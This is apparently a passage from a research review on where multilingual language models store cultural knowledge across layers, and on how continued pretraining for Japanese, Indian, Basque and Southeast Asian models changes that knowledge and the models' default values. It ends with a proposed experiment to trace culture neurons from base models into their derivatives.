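### The three-stage account

On this account, early layers turn text in any language into a shared representation of meaning. Middle layers work on that meaning, and late layers put the result into the output language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) credits the idea to several groups, including Wendler and colleagues, who asked in 2024 whether Llama models work in English. In 2025 Wu and colleagues proposed a broader version, the semantic hub hypothesis, in which the shared representation also covers other types of data.

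Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens. A model with N layers turns its last state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P = softmax(U · norm(h_N))

Here norm rescales the state, U is a matrix with one row per token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The lens applies the same formula to an earlier state, hₗ, to show which token the model would predict if it stopped at layer l.

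*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used the lens on translations of noun phrases. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, the middle layers favoured English words whatever the target language, but arranged them in that language's word order. In a translation from German into Spanish, for example, "house" would come before "red". Another multilingual model, mGPT, showed no English signal, so the shared space need not be English.

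In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), the lens showed candidate translations in different languages separating only in layers 16 to 23, the last third of a 24-layer model. The researchers had grouped the layers into three blocks to match the account, so the exact boundary is partly their choice.

The lens tends to detect information too late because the model learns U to read the last state, and a middle layer may hold the same information in a form that U cannot read. Activation patching avoids this problem because it tests whether a state changes the output. *When Meanings Meet* cites Dumas and colleagues, who in 2025 patched concepts from one language into another. If a state copied from prompts in one language makes the model name the same concept in another, the state must carry the concept separately from the language.

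The meaning of "shared" is less clear. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity from alignment. Two languages are similar in a model if the same concepts are neighbours in both, and aligned if the concepts also have the same coordinates. A map of a city and a rotated copy of it are similar but not aligned. The researchers generated artificial languages whose grammars had the same upper-level rules but different lower-level ones. Similarity peaked in the middle layers, but alignment appeared only when the training data contained enough mixed-language sentences.

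The distinction matters for neurons because, if the representations of English and Korean are merely similar, a neuron that responds to weddings in English may not respond to them in Korean, even if "wedding" is close to "bride" in both languages. Information about the language may also persist in the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) started from the expectation that languages would be harder to tell apart there, but the paper's full title gives the answer as "Everywhere".

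### Results by depth

The table compares the results of three more studies on cultural content with those of earlier studies. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, traced the names of gods and other mythical figures through 18 models. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, steered Google's Gemma 3 12B towards local answers. *CulTrace* (2025) presents a method for turning a layer's internal state into a written description of what the model is processing.

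| Study | Model | What the method measures | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | How much more often a neuron is active for one culture | Clusters at 0 and 0.21–0.29 |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | gemma-3-12b-it | A neuron's estimated contribution to choosing the right answer | 0.15–0.29 for almost half of the neurons |
| *CulTrace* | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Where descriptions of the state start to mention the topic and culture | From 0.16 |
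| Arif and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Where blocking a false norm has most of its effect | 0.38–0.48 |
| Han, Agrawal and Briakou | Gemma 3 12B | Where a hint about the country most improves local answers | 0.58 |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | 18 models | Where copying a state most often changes which culture's name the model prefers | Median 0.89 |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | 18 models | Where the lens begins to show the right name | Median 0.96 |
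| Namazifard and Galke | Four models | How selectively a neuron is active on a culture's texts | Upper layers |

These results may be compatible. One layer could retrieve a fact, later layers could carry it, and the last few could make the right word the most probable. But some of the differences between the results come from the methods.

### Early and late neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues describe their culture-general neurons as lying in shallow to middle layers. In gemma-3-12b-it, which has 48 layers, these neurons are densest in the first third of the model. The MLP blocks of layer 7 and layers 9 to 14 contain 3,880 of the 8,087 neurons, an average of 554 per block, while the other 41 MLP blocks average at most 103. Layer 13 has the most, with 785, and also contains the top neuron for South Korea.

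CULNIG, the paper's method for selecting neurons, favours early layers because it uses each neuron's highest score over all tokens. A neuron in the last layer can affect the answer only at the last token, because no later attention block can pass on what it adds at other tokens. A neuron in layer 10 can affect the answer from any token in the question, so it has many more chances of a high score.

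The other reason is that the model answers with a letter. A late neuron that helps write the word "jelly" contributes nothing when the answer is "D". Running CULNIG on questions the model must answer in words would show whether it identifies more late neurons.

When Yamamoto and colleagues averaged the scores over tokens instead of taking the highest score, most of the selected neurons were in very shallow and very deep layers. The ablation results favour the original selection, but the neurons' distribution across layers clearly depends on how the method combines scores.

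CAPE, the entropy method, has the opposite bias. It counts activity on running text, and its test, perplexity, depends heavily on the late layers, which determine the exact wording. On the three-stage account, the upper layers turn meaning into words, so the location of CAPE's neurons supports Yamamoto and colleagues' suspicion that most of them are really language neurons. The smaller peak near the bottom of Llama-2-7b fits this view, since both ends of a model process the words themselves. Namazifard and Galke instead associate the upper layers with higher-level meaning.

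Zhao and colleagues, who studied questions about images, place culture-sensitive neurons in the middle to late layers in their introduction but in the early to middle layers in a later summary. Their more detailed account of Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports the summary. The neurons cluster in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8 of 28 and are relatively sparse in deeper layers, although ConAct, the paper's preferred score, selects neurons more evenly across the middle and late layers. The paper's charts use a logarithmic colour scale, which makes sparse layers look fuller.

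In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, the location of culture-specific neurons depends on the score used to select them. ConAct selects relatively many neurons in layers 0 to 6. A score based on a neuron's deviation from its average selects them mainly in layers 15 to 24 of 32, and the entropy score tends to select them in the earliest and latest layers. The model's stages of processing cannot explain this disagreement, because the model and questions are the same. Ablation does not show which location is correct, because ablating the neurons selected by ConAct or the deviation score had at most a slightly selective effect in this model.

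### The names of gods in 18 models

Language models name Zeus more reliably than Ukko, the Finnish thunder god. Chelombitko and colleagues asked whether models lack the less familiar names or store them but fail to produce them. They took 27 roles and themes, such as the sun god and the theft of fire, from a standard index of folklore. For each one, they listed a figure from each of ten cultures.

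They used probes to find out what the models represent. A probe can show that a model's internal states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. The model read sentences of the form "Ukko embodies the role of the thunder god", which never mentioned the culture, and the probe had to identify the culture from the states at the name's tokens.

At the best layer of each model, the probes were right 79% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, a classifier given only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time. When asked for a name, the models answered correctly only 26% of the time, but this rose to 67% when they could choose from the ten cultures' names for the same role.

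Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish the cultures but lose the distinction when they generate an answer. The experiment does not quite show this, because the probe and the multiple-choice test both supply the name, whereas a free answer requires the model to recall it. A person might recognise Ukko as Finnish but be unable to name the Finnish thunder god.

The wrong answers also look more like guesses than like suppressed knowledge. When a model failed on all five phrasings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If a familiar Greek name were displacing the Finnish one, the same wrong name should come up repeatedly. The multiple-choice test provides better evidence of displacement, since 49% of the wrong answers about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart. But the two traditions overlap, and the dataset lists Prometheus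 for both.

Chelombitko and colleagues argue that continued pretraining on under-represented cultures could not directly correct most of the errors, because the models already represent those cultures. But if the models cannot recall the names, more text about Ukko might correct the errors.

The probes worked best at different depths in different model families: early in Gemma, around the middle in Yi and late in some others. The lens results were much more uniform. The first token of the right name did not become the top prediction in 5% of cases until a relative depth of 0.88 to 0.97. Greek and Roman names appeared sooner than the others, by about 1.3 layers in a 32-layer model. Because the lens tends to detect information late, these figures show when the name becomes readable as a word, and the model may have retrieved it much earlier.

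For the patching test, the researchers took two prompts about the same role in different cultures, copied the model's state from the first into the second, and checked whether the model came to prefer the name from the first culture. Copying made little difference in the first third of the layers, had a growing effect through the middle layers, and worked best at a median depth of 0.89. At its best layer, the median model switched preference in 75% of cases.

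The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers patched only every fourth layer and made only 20 comparisons per layer (five roles for each of four pairs of cultures). In a 32-layer model, the tested layers are an eighth of the depth apart, so a peak at 0.89 of the depth is less than one interval from the end.

A late peak would be expected wherever the knowledge comes from, because near the end of the model the state at the last token already contains the answer, and copying that state transfers it. The growing effect in the middle is more informative. It fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that the content of a translation became available at the last token at depths of 0.44 to 0.59.

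Chelombitko and colleagues also asked the questions in modern languages associated with the cultures, such as Finnish and Mandarin. Whether a model answered correctly correlated more strongly between phrasings in the same language (0.57) than between languages (0.29). Counting a question as correct if the model got it right in either language raised the score by eight percentage points over the better language alone. Whether a model can recall a name therefore depends partly on the language of the question, even if much of the underlying knowledge is shared.

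The language of the questions made a large difference for some cultures. Models scored 24 points higher on Greek figures in English than in Modern Greek, but six or seven points higher on Finnish and Chinese figures in the local language. The Finnish and Chinese result is weak, because scores for Mesopotamian figures differed by four points even though both sets of questions were in English.

### Shared knowledge and local answers

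Cross-lingual alignment brings a model's internal states for different languages closer together, so that what the model learned in one language helps in another. This is useful for questions like how much of the human body is water, but it could be harmful when someone asks in Greek for the emergency number and the model answers 911.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou tested four alignment methods on Gemma 3 12B in six languages. They measured shared knowledge with a translated general-knowledge exam and local knowledge with questions from BLEnD. They removed the country's name from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. All four methods generally improved the exam scores and lowered the BLEnD scores. One method, which trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, raised the exam score by 1.9 points and lowered the BLEnD score by 3.4.

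The researchers then compared two steering vectors. The English vector is the average state for English questions minus the average for the same questions in another language. The local vector is the average state for questions that name the country minus the average for the same questions without the country's name. They added each vector at different layers of a Gemma model they had trained on translated instructions. The English vector worked best at layer 20 of 48 and the local vector at layer 28.

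They describe layer 28 as deep, but it is only 58% of the way through the model. It also falls within layers 16 to 32, where they found the greatest overlap between languages. So the local vector works best in the most shared part of the model, if "shared" means overlapping states.

The effects are small. When the researchers applied the vectors at a middle layer, the English vector raised the exam score by 0.16 points and the local vector raised the BLEnD score by 1.22. They compared layers on samples of only 100 questions, although they report a similar trend on the test set. The order of the two peaks is more believable than their exact positions.

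Steering at both layers improved both kinds of score. This suggests that alignment had partly suppressed the local answers without erasing them. The most strongly aligned models responded less to steering, which the researchers interpret as a sign that some cultural detail was permanently lost. But since the questions named no country, the models may instead have become worse at inferring the country from the language.

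Han, Agrawal and Briakou also plotted the internal states along the directions in which they varied most. At layer 20, the exam questions in different languages merged after alignment, while the BLEnD questions stayed largely separate by language. At layer 28, they partly converged. Even the strictest alignment method, which explicitly pulls translations together at layer 24, left the BLEnD questions separate in the middle layers.

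This is evidence, though not conclusive, against calling cultural content "shared" just because it is in the middle layers. The exam questions are translations of one another, whereas the BLEnD questions may have different answer options for each country, and different text would produce different states. Such a plot can also hide similarities along other directions. Ablating the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues selected with English questions also made answers in local languages worse, so some of the neurons must be used for several languages, and "partly shared" seems a fairer description.

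### Early retrieval and late wording

One way to reconcile these results is that the model retrieves cultural facts in early layers, carries them forward in the running state, uses them to select an answer around the middle layers, and puts the answer into words in late layers.

*CulTrace* gives this view some support. From layer 5 onwards, the descriptions of the model's state concern the question's topic and culture in general, and in later layers they narrow to the answer. But a language model generates these descriptions and may add plausible details that the state does not contain. An early mention of the topic could also come directly from the question's wording.

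If the model retrieves cultural knowledge in early layers, that would explain why ablating the neurons that CULNIG finds harms both English multiple-choice answers and short answers in other languages. If it puts that knowledge into words in late layers, that would explain why the lens shows the right name only near the end, and why ablating CAPE's neurons made no significant difference on English multiple-choice questions, where the model does not have to write a culture's words.

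However, CAPE's pure culture neurons hardly affected perplexity in the replication either. If these neurons put cultural content into words, the model should have become worse at predicting those words. The disagreement between selection scores in LLaVA is also unexplained.

Studies of factual knowledge don't all point to early layers either. Yamamoto and colleagues cite work from 2022 that used a gradient-based method similar to theirs and found neurons for facts in the deep layers of BERT, an older language model. BERT learned to fill in missing words, so the result may not carry over to models that learn to predict the next word.

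The local steering vector's effect at layer 28 is also hard to explain if Gemma retrieves cultural facts mostly in layers 7 to 14, because information about the country would arrive too late to guide retrieval. It could still help with multiple-choice questions, since the early layers may already have linked each option to a country, leaving the later layers to choose between them. Questions without options could test this explanation. If it is right, the vector should work better on those questions when applied before layer 14 than at layer 28.

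Early retrieval would also be a problem for the three-stage account. In Gemma 3 12B, the states of different languages overlap most in layers 16 to 32, but the layers with the most culture-general neurons come earlier. If the model retrieves facts about Indonesia before it has fully converted the question into a shared form, the language of the question could affect which facts it retrieves. This would fit the gains from asking about a culture in its own language, and the finding that models can often give a mythical figure's name in one language but not in another.

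It would also weaken the first premise of the argument about inherited culture, that cultural content is in middle layers that serve all languages. In Gemma, the neurons that contribute most to cultural answers are mainly in earlier layers, and the states in the middle layers still differ by language on cultural questions. The middle layers may use cultural knowledge without storing most of it.

Researchers could test this more directly by ablating the culture-general neurons in layers 7 to 14 of Gemma and then applying probes and the lens to the later layers. If those neurons retrieve the facts, the right answer should become harder to detect in every later layer. If the answer remains detectable, the model must have another source for it.

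## What continued pretraining on a national language changes

Even if a model's middle layers held all its cultural content, a model derived from it would inherit that content intact only if continued pretraining barely changed those layers. Whether that happens depends on what counts as a change and on how the developers train the model.

### Three measures of change

The most direct measure compares weights. If W is a matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix in the derivative, the relative change is

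‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports this figure as a percentage. Suppose a matrix has three weights, 3, 4 and 12, so that its norm is 13. If training raises the 12 to 12.13, the relative change is 0.13/13, or 1%. Raising the 3 to 3.13 also gives 1%, although that weight grows by more than 4%.

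The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. If training doubled one neuron's row in the up projection U and halved its column in the down projection D, both matrices would change but the MLP block would compute exactly the same output. Even changes that alter the computation can have little effect. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training a random subset of a model's weights on mathematics left its predicted tokens almost the same, while training a chosen subset to a similar extent changed them.

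A second measure compares internal states. One runs both models on the same text and computes the cosine between their states h and h′ at each layer:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The result is 1 if the two states point in the same direction. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) applied this measure to the final outputs of 82 adapted video-retrieval models. Models whose outputs stayed closer to the base model's tended to keep more of their general ability (correlation 0.92). Models whose weights changed more tended to keep less, but this correlation was weaker (−0.47), and there was no clear relationship after controlling for the closeness of the outputs.

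The third approach is to restore the base model's weights in some layers of the derivative and see how its answers change. This measures the effect on behaviour directly, but it combines layers that were never trained together, so a fall in performance may come from the mismatch.

### Where the weights change

Some of the evidence that language training leaves the middle layers largely unchanged comes from fine-tuning. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on Japanese. The attention weights changed most in the first and last couple of layers. The feed-forward weights changed by more than the chosen threshold, an average of 0.000019 per weight in a matrix row, only in the last few layers. *CoCo-CoLa* (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets that differed only in language. In some layers of Llama 3.2 models,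 the feed-forward weights changed substantially for every language except English, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did so for English too.

Continued pretraining usually involves far more text and can change more of the model. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, trained a small Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts. The largest changes were in the embeddings, which turn tokens into the model's first internal state, and in the output head, which turns the last state into predictions. The MLP gate projections in layers 21 to 23 had the next largest changes. The paper names two different Qwen models, but both have 36 layers, so these gates are at a relative depth of about 0.6.

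Chen and colleagues report absolute norms of change, which grow with the size of a matrix. If every weight changes equally, a matrix with 16 times as many weights has a norm four times as large. Matrix size may largely explain why the embeddings and output head have the largest norms, but it cannot explain the differences between gate projections, which are the same size in every layer.

The training mix can matter more than the language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B on Basque text, either alone or mixed with 20% English. After 1,000 steps, the Basque-only model's weights had moved 15 times as far from the base model as the mixed model's had. They moved further in the first ten steps than the mixed model's weights did in all of training.

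| Model | Basque perplexity | Accuracy on Basque tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.64 | 27.4 |
| Trained on Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 |
| Trained on Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 |

The much larger weight change did not make the model better at Basque. Elhady and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA changed the weights even less than including English did, but it barely improved accuracy on the Basque tests. So a derivative whose weights have hardly changed may have learned the language well or learned little of use.

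Developers can also choose in advance which layers to leave unchanged. *Enemray* (2026) describes a model for Hassaniya, an Arabic variety spoken mainly in Mauritania, whose continued pretraining updates only the first ten and last two of 42 layers. Premise 2, that continued pretraining barely changes the middle layers, is therefore true of this stage by design, but the later instruction training adapts every layer. The first ten layers also extend to a relative depth of 0.21, which overlaps the range of 0.15 to 0.29 where many of the neurons that contribute to cultural answers lie in Gemma 3 12B.

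No one seems to have published layer-by-layer comparisons of the Japanese Swallow models, the Southeast Asian SEA-LION or the Indonesian Sahabat-AI with their base models. Where developers have released both sets of weights, anyone with enough memory to load them could make such a comparison.

### Putting the base model's layers back

Ahuja and Blevins tested the effect of such changes in their 32-language version of gemma-3-4b. For a group of layers G, they set the weights to

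θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_adapted − θ_base)

and kept the adapted weights in all other layers. At α = 1 the group keeps its adapted weights, at α = 0 it returns to those of the base model, and at α = 0.5 it is halfway between.

Ahuja and Blevins divided the model's 34 layers into the first 9, the middle 19 and the last 6. Restoring the middle group raised accuracy on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, by 7.69 points, recovering most of the roughly ten points lost through training. No other group recovered as much. But the middle group contains more than half the layers, so it might have the largest effect even if every layer mattered equally. They therefore also restored six layers at a time. In the table, layers are numbered from 0, and ChrF measures how closely a translation matches a reference, character by character.

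| Layers restored | Relative depth | Change in Belebele accuracy (points) | Change in translation score (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0–0.15 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | 0.15–0.29 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | 0.29–0.44 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | 0.71–0.85 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | 0.79–0.94 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | 0.82–0.97 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Six layers of the middle group recover 5.9 points on their own, so the group's size does not explain the result. Layers 5 to 10 recover 4.1 points, and they are at the same relative depth as the blocks with the most culture-general neurons in the larger Gemma 3 12B. The exact peak is uncertain because the published results cover only selected windows, and none includes layers 16 to 23.

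In this model, then, continued pretraining changed the early-middle and middle layers enough to affect its answers. It is less clear that the change involved knowledge, because Belebele provides the passage containing the answer and a model needs to recall very little. Accuracy in English also fell, from 81.3% to 67.4%, which suggests that the model became worse at answering such questions in general.

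One reason may be that English made up only about 3% of the training text. Elhady and colleagues found that training without English damaged Llama 2's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt, and the Belebele prompts included two examples.

A national model usually covers one language or a few related ones, so the separate "experts" that Ahuja and Blevins trained for each language family may be a better comparison. The experts averaged 69.6% on Belebele, compared with 69.9% for the base model, and restoring layers 10 to 15 raised their average by only 1.6 points, to 71.2%. They were also trained with a lower learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), so the smaller effect may not be due to the narrower choice of languages.

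The joint model kept most of what it had learned about predicting text in the new languages when layers 10 to 15 were restored. Its perplexity rose from 7.20 to 7.55, compared with 10.19 for the base model. Freezing these layers while training the experts had a similarly small effect, with an average perplexity of 7.56 instead of 7.30. Developers could therefore leave some of the middle layers unchanged and still teach a model a language.

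Restoring layers might also weaken translation into English. In the joint model, restoring layers 10 to 15 lowered the score for translation into English by 2.9 to 11.0 ChrF, depending on the language family, but for translation out of English by at most 1.3. The changes in these layers seem to have helped the model translate from the other languages, even though they hurt its reading comprehension.

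### Training the blocks that contain culture neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues measured cultural knowledge, which Ahuja and Blevins did not, in a fine-tuning experiment on gemma-3-12b-it. They updated only about 10% of the parameters at a time, choosing either the seven MLP blocks with the most culture-general neurons (layers 7 and 9 to 14) or blocks with no such neurons. The second group was mostly attention blocks from across the model, plus the MLP blocks of layers 41 and 43.

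They trained the model for 600 steps on QNLI or MRPC, the English sentence-pair tasks they had also used as comparison tests. The results depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Culture-rich blocks updated | Blocks without culture neurons updated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Almost no effect on cultural scores | Almost no effect on cultural scores |
| 0.00003 | Cultural scores fall | Little effect on cultural scores |
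| 0.00005 | Cultural scores fall early in training | Cultural scores fall as training continues |

At the middle rate, the model improved on the task it was trained on, regardless of which blocks the researchers updated. At the highest rate, it did not improve on QNLI when they updated the culture-rich blocks, so the training may have damaged more than cultural knowledge.

The two sets of blocks also differ in ways unrelated to culture. One consists entirely of MLP blocks in the first third of the model, while the other is mostly attention blocks and includes some of the last layers. Early MLP blocks may simply be easier to damage. A better control would use MLP blocks at similar depths that contain fewer culture neurons. A test of geography or chemistry would also help, because if those scores fell as much as the cultural scores, the loss would not be specific to culture.

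Training on an English task is also only indirect evidence about continued pretraining on a national language. QNLI and MRPC contain almost nothing about how people live, so training on them can erode cultural knowledge but hardly add any. Training on a large body of Indonesian text can add cultural knowledge as well as erode it. The Yamamoto experiment also used much less training, with 600 steps of 16 examples. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports 150 billion tokens of continued pretraining for its smaller model, which works out at about 18,000 steps of more than eight million tokens each.

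The learning rates, however, are in the same range. The smaller SEA-LION model had a maximum rate of 0.00003 and the larger one 0.00001, while Elhady and colleagues used 0.0001. The thresholds don't transfer directly, because the effect of a learning rate also depends on the number of steps and the data. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can change cultural answers through the blocks where culture neurons are most common. If culture neurons instead lie mostly in the upper layers, as Namazifard and Galke report, unchanged middle layers would protect them even less.

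### Japanese and Indian models on cultural tests

Japanese derivatives often score much higher than their base models on questions about Japan, which suggests that they don't simply keep the cultural knowledge of their bases. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) compared four Japanese models with their bases on two Japanese question-answering tests, NIILC and JAQKET, and on the questions about Japanese culture in the exam collection JMMLU.

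| Base → derivative | NIILC | JMMLU (culture) | JAQKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → Swallow | 30.7 → 58.3 | 71.6 → 85.7 | 27.5 → 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → bakeneko | 35.4 → 32.3 | 84.3 → 83.5 | 48.4 → 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → ABEJA | 26.8 → 42.5 | 84.3 → 90.9 | 49.9 → 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → ELYZA | 26.8 → 36.2 | 84.3 → 87.3 | 49.9 → 61.7 |

Swallow nearly doubled its base model's score on one test and more than doubled it on another. All four derivatives also went through instruction tuning, so the gains may not come entirely from continued pretraining. Some of the gains may also reflect better Japanese rather than greater cultural knowledge. Even so, the cultural knowledge of both Swallow and ABEJA very likely changed.

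Takase and Honda also found that scores on these tests rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, whether a model was built on a foreign base or trained from scratch. The fit is loose (R² = 0.57), and they had to estimate the Japanese share of the training data from the languages of the text the models generated. Still, the result suggests that a strong foreign base contributes little to knowledge of Japan beyond what comes from the Japanese text in its own training data. Sarashina2.2-3B, a small model trained largely on Japanese, scored 52.0 on NIILC and 68.2 on JAQKET, close to the scores of the much larger Swallow.

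The results for India are very different. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared four Indian models with their base models on CulturalBench questions about India and the United States. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base → derivative | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Gajendra-7B | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama-2-7B → Airavata-7B | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
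| Gemma-7B → Aryabhatta-8B | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B → Sarvam-M-24B | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Three of the four models became worse at questions about India after adaptation, but there were only 46 of these questions, so each is worth about two percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues asked each question 120 times with the options in different orders, which reduces the effect of option order but doesn't add to the aspects of Indian culture tested. They also describe the adaptation as fine-tuning, so the results may not generalize well to training on billions of tokens of Indian text.

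Results vary even among models with the same base and similar aims. *LoraxBench* (2025) tested models in 20 Indonesian languages. Sahabat-AI, which builds on Google's Gemma, did better than Gemma at causal reasoning and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. SEA-LION v3, also built on Gemma, did not show the same improvement and became worse at answering questions. These are general language tests, but they suggest that continued pretraining does not have a single, predictable effect.

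*SEA-LION-v4.8* reports broader cultural gains for its larger model, whose overall score on a set of Southeast Asian tests rose from 49.30 to 63.44. Some of these gains may come from later training, in which a stronger model scored this model's responses. The continued pretraining relied heavily on instructions, reasoning problems and translations to and from English, which do not necessarily describe life in Southeast Asia.

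### Values in the Indian models

Knowing more about a country need not change a model's values or its default advice. Agarwal and colleagues compared models' answers with public opinion, using 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they calculated

[Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

where Sim is the similarity between two distributions of answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.6 to India and 0.7 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.5. The result is −0.1/0.5, or −0.2, which means that the model leans towards the United States by a fifth of the possible amount.

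None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M averaged about −0.22, further towards the United States than its base model. This fits the idea that national models keep the foreign values of their base models. But Sarvam-M's lean grew, so some of it must have come from the adaptation, perhaps from instruction data written or translated from an American point of view.

A model can lean towards the United States without reproducing American opinion. When asked about military rule, Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, while 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose that answer.

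The researchers also tested the models' writing suggestions without asking for them to be Indian or American. They had 115 Indian participants write short texts about subjects such as their favourite festival, some of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Both models introduced Westernised or exoticised writing. This test is closer than a quiz to the default behaviour at issue in the argument about inheritance, but it cannot show where the default came from because it did not include suggestions from Sarvam-M's base model.

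### Unchanged neurons in a changed model

Premise 3, that a derivative inherits whatever training does not change, can hold for the weights and still fail for the answers. Take the Japanese question about the colour of a pumpkin, which GPT-4o answered with "orange". Suppose that an unchanged middle layer writes a signal of 2.0 for "orange" and 1.5 for "green", and that a later layer multiplies each signal by a weight (the numbers are invented):

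| | Weight for orange | Weight for green | Final signals | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.5 | Orange |
| Derivative | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 and 2.25 | Green |

The derivative's middle layer still favors orange, as in the base model, but the derivative gives the Japanese answer. A change in earlier layers could have a similar effect by giving an unchanged neuron different inputs. For example, a neuron that adds 1.0 to its input and is active when the sum is above zero would be active on an input of −0.5 in the base model. If training changed that input to −1.5, the neuron would be inactive.

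The opposite can also happen. A derivative's scores on Japanese quizzes could rise while its default answer stayed orange.

Which layers learn new knowledge best may depend on the type of knowledge. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B facts, behaviours and other skills by applying LoRA to only its early, middle or late layers. Of these three regions, late layers learned new facts best and early layers did poorly, but training the whole model worked better still. For behaviours, late layers were best at learning the action and middle layers at learning when to apply it.

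By analogy, continued pretraining could add facts about Indonesia through the late layers, while recognizing when to follow Indonesian customs would depend more on the middle layers. If the middle layers didn't change, the model might keep defaulting to foreign customs even as it learned more local facts. But the experiments taught small sets of invented rules and facts, and models may learn a whole language and its culture differently.

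### A direct test

No published study seems to have identified culture neurons in a base model and followed them into its language-adapted derivative. In the closest precedent, Le and Li identified language-specific neurons in LLaMA2-7B and then tested the same neurons in its chat version. Such comparisons are possible because further training keeps each neuron in its place, so neuron 500 in layer 10 of the base model corresponds to neuron 500 in the same layer of the derivative.

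Indonesia would be a good country for the test. BLEnD covers it but not Japan, and Sahabat-AI and SEA-LION v3 both build on Gemma, the family in which Yamamoto and colleagues found culture neurons that were fairly specific to culture. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Select neurons for Indonesia and for the United States in both the base and the derivative, using the same questions and method. Select them again from each half of the questions, to see how much the sets differ within a single model.
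2. Measure how far each selected neuron's weights have moved, and compare this with random neurons in the same layers. If culture neurons have changed by 1% and random ones by 3%, training has largely spared them. Compare their activations on the same questions too.
3. Put the base model's weights back into the selected neurons of the derivative, then separately into the same number of random neurons, and finally into whole layers. Also make the reverse swap, from derivative to base.
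4. After each swap, measure knowledge of Indonesia and the United States with short-answer questions in Indonesian and English. Measure default norms by asking for advice with and without the country's name, as Arif and colleagues do.

Several results would help to distinguish inheritance from change:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Restoring the culture neurons removes much of the derivative's new knowledge of Indonesia | Training rewrote existing culture neurons |
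| The new knowledge survives the restoration | Training stored it elsewhere |
| Advice without a country's name matches American norms as often in the derivative as in the base | The derivative kept the default |
| Restoring the culture neurons makes that advice more American | Training had changed the default through these neurons |

A crosscoder could complement the test. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several models, with a separate decoder for each. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes using it to follow features through successive rounds of training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Qwen with Llama and found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Training a crosscoder on Qwen and one of its Japanese derivatives could show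 whether the Party feature remains in the derivative. Changing the feature's value in both models would show whether it still affects their answers.

The test also needs a second model, trained from the same base on an equal amount of English text, because any further training can change weights and erode old knowledge. Only changes in the Indonesian model that are absent from the English one would be due to the Indonesian language or to what the texts contain about Indonesia.
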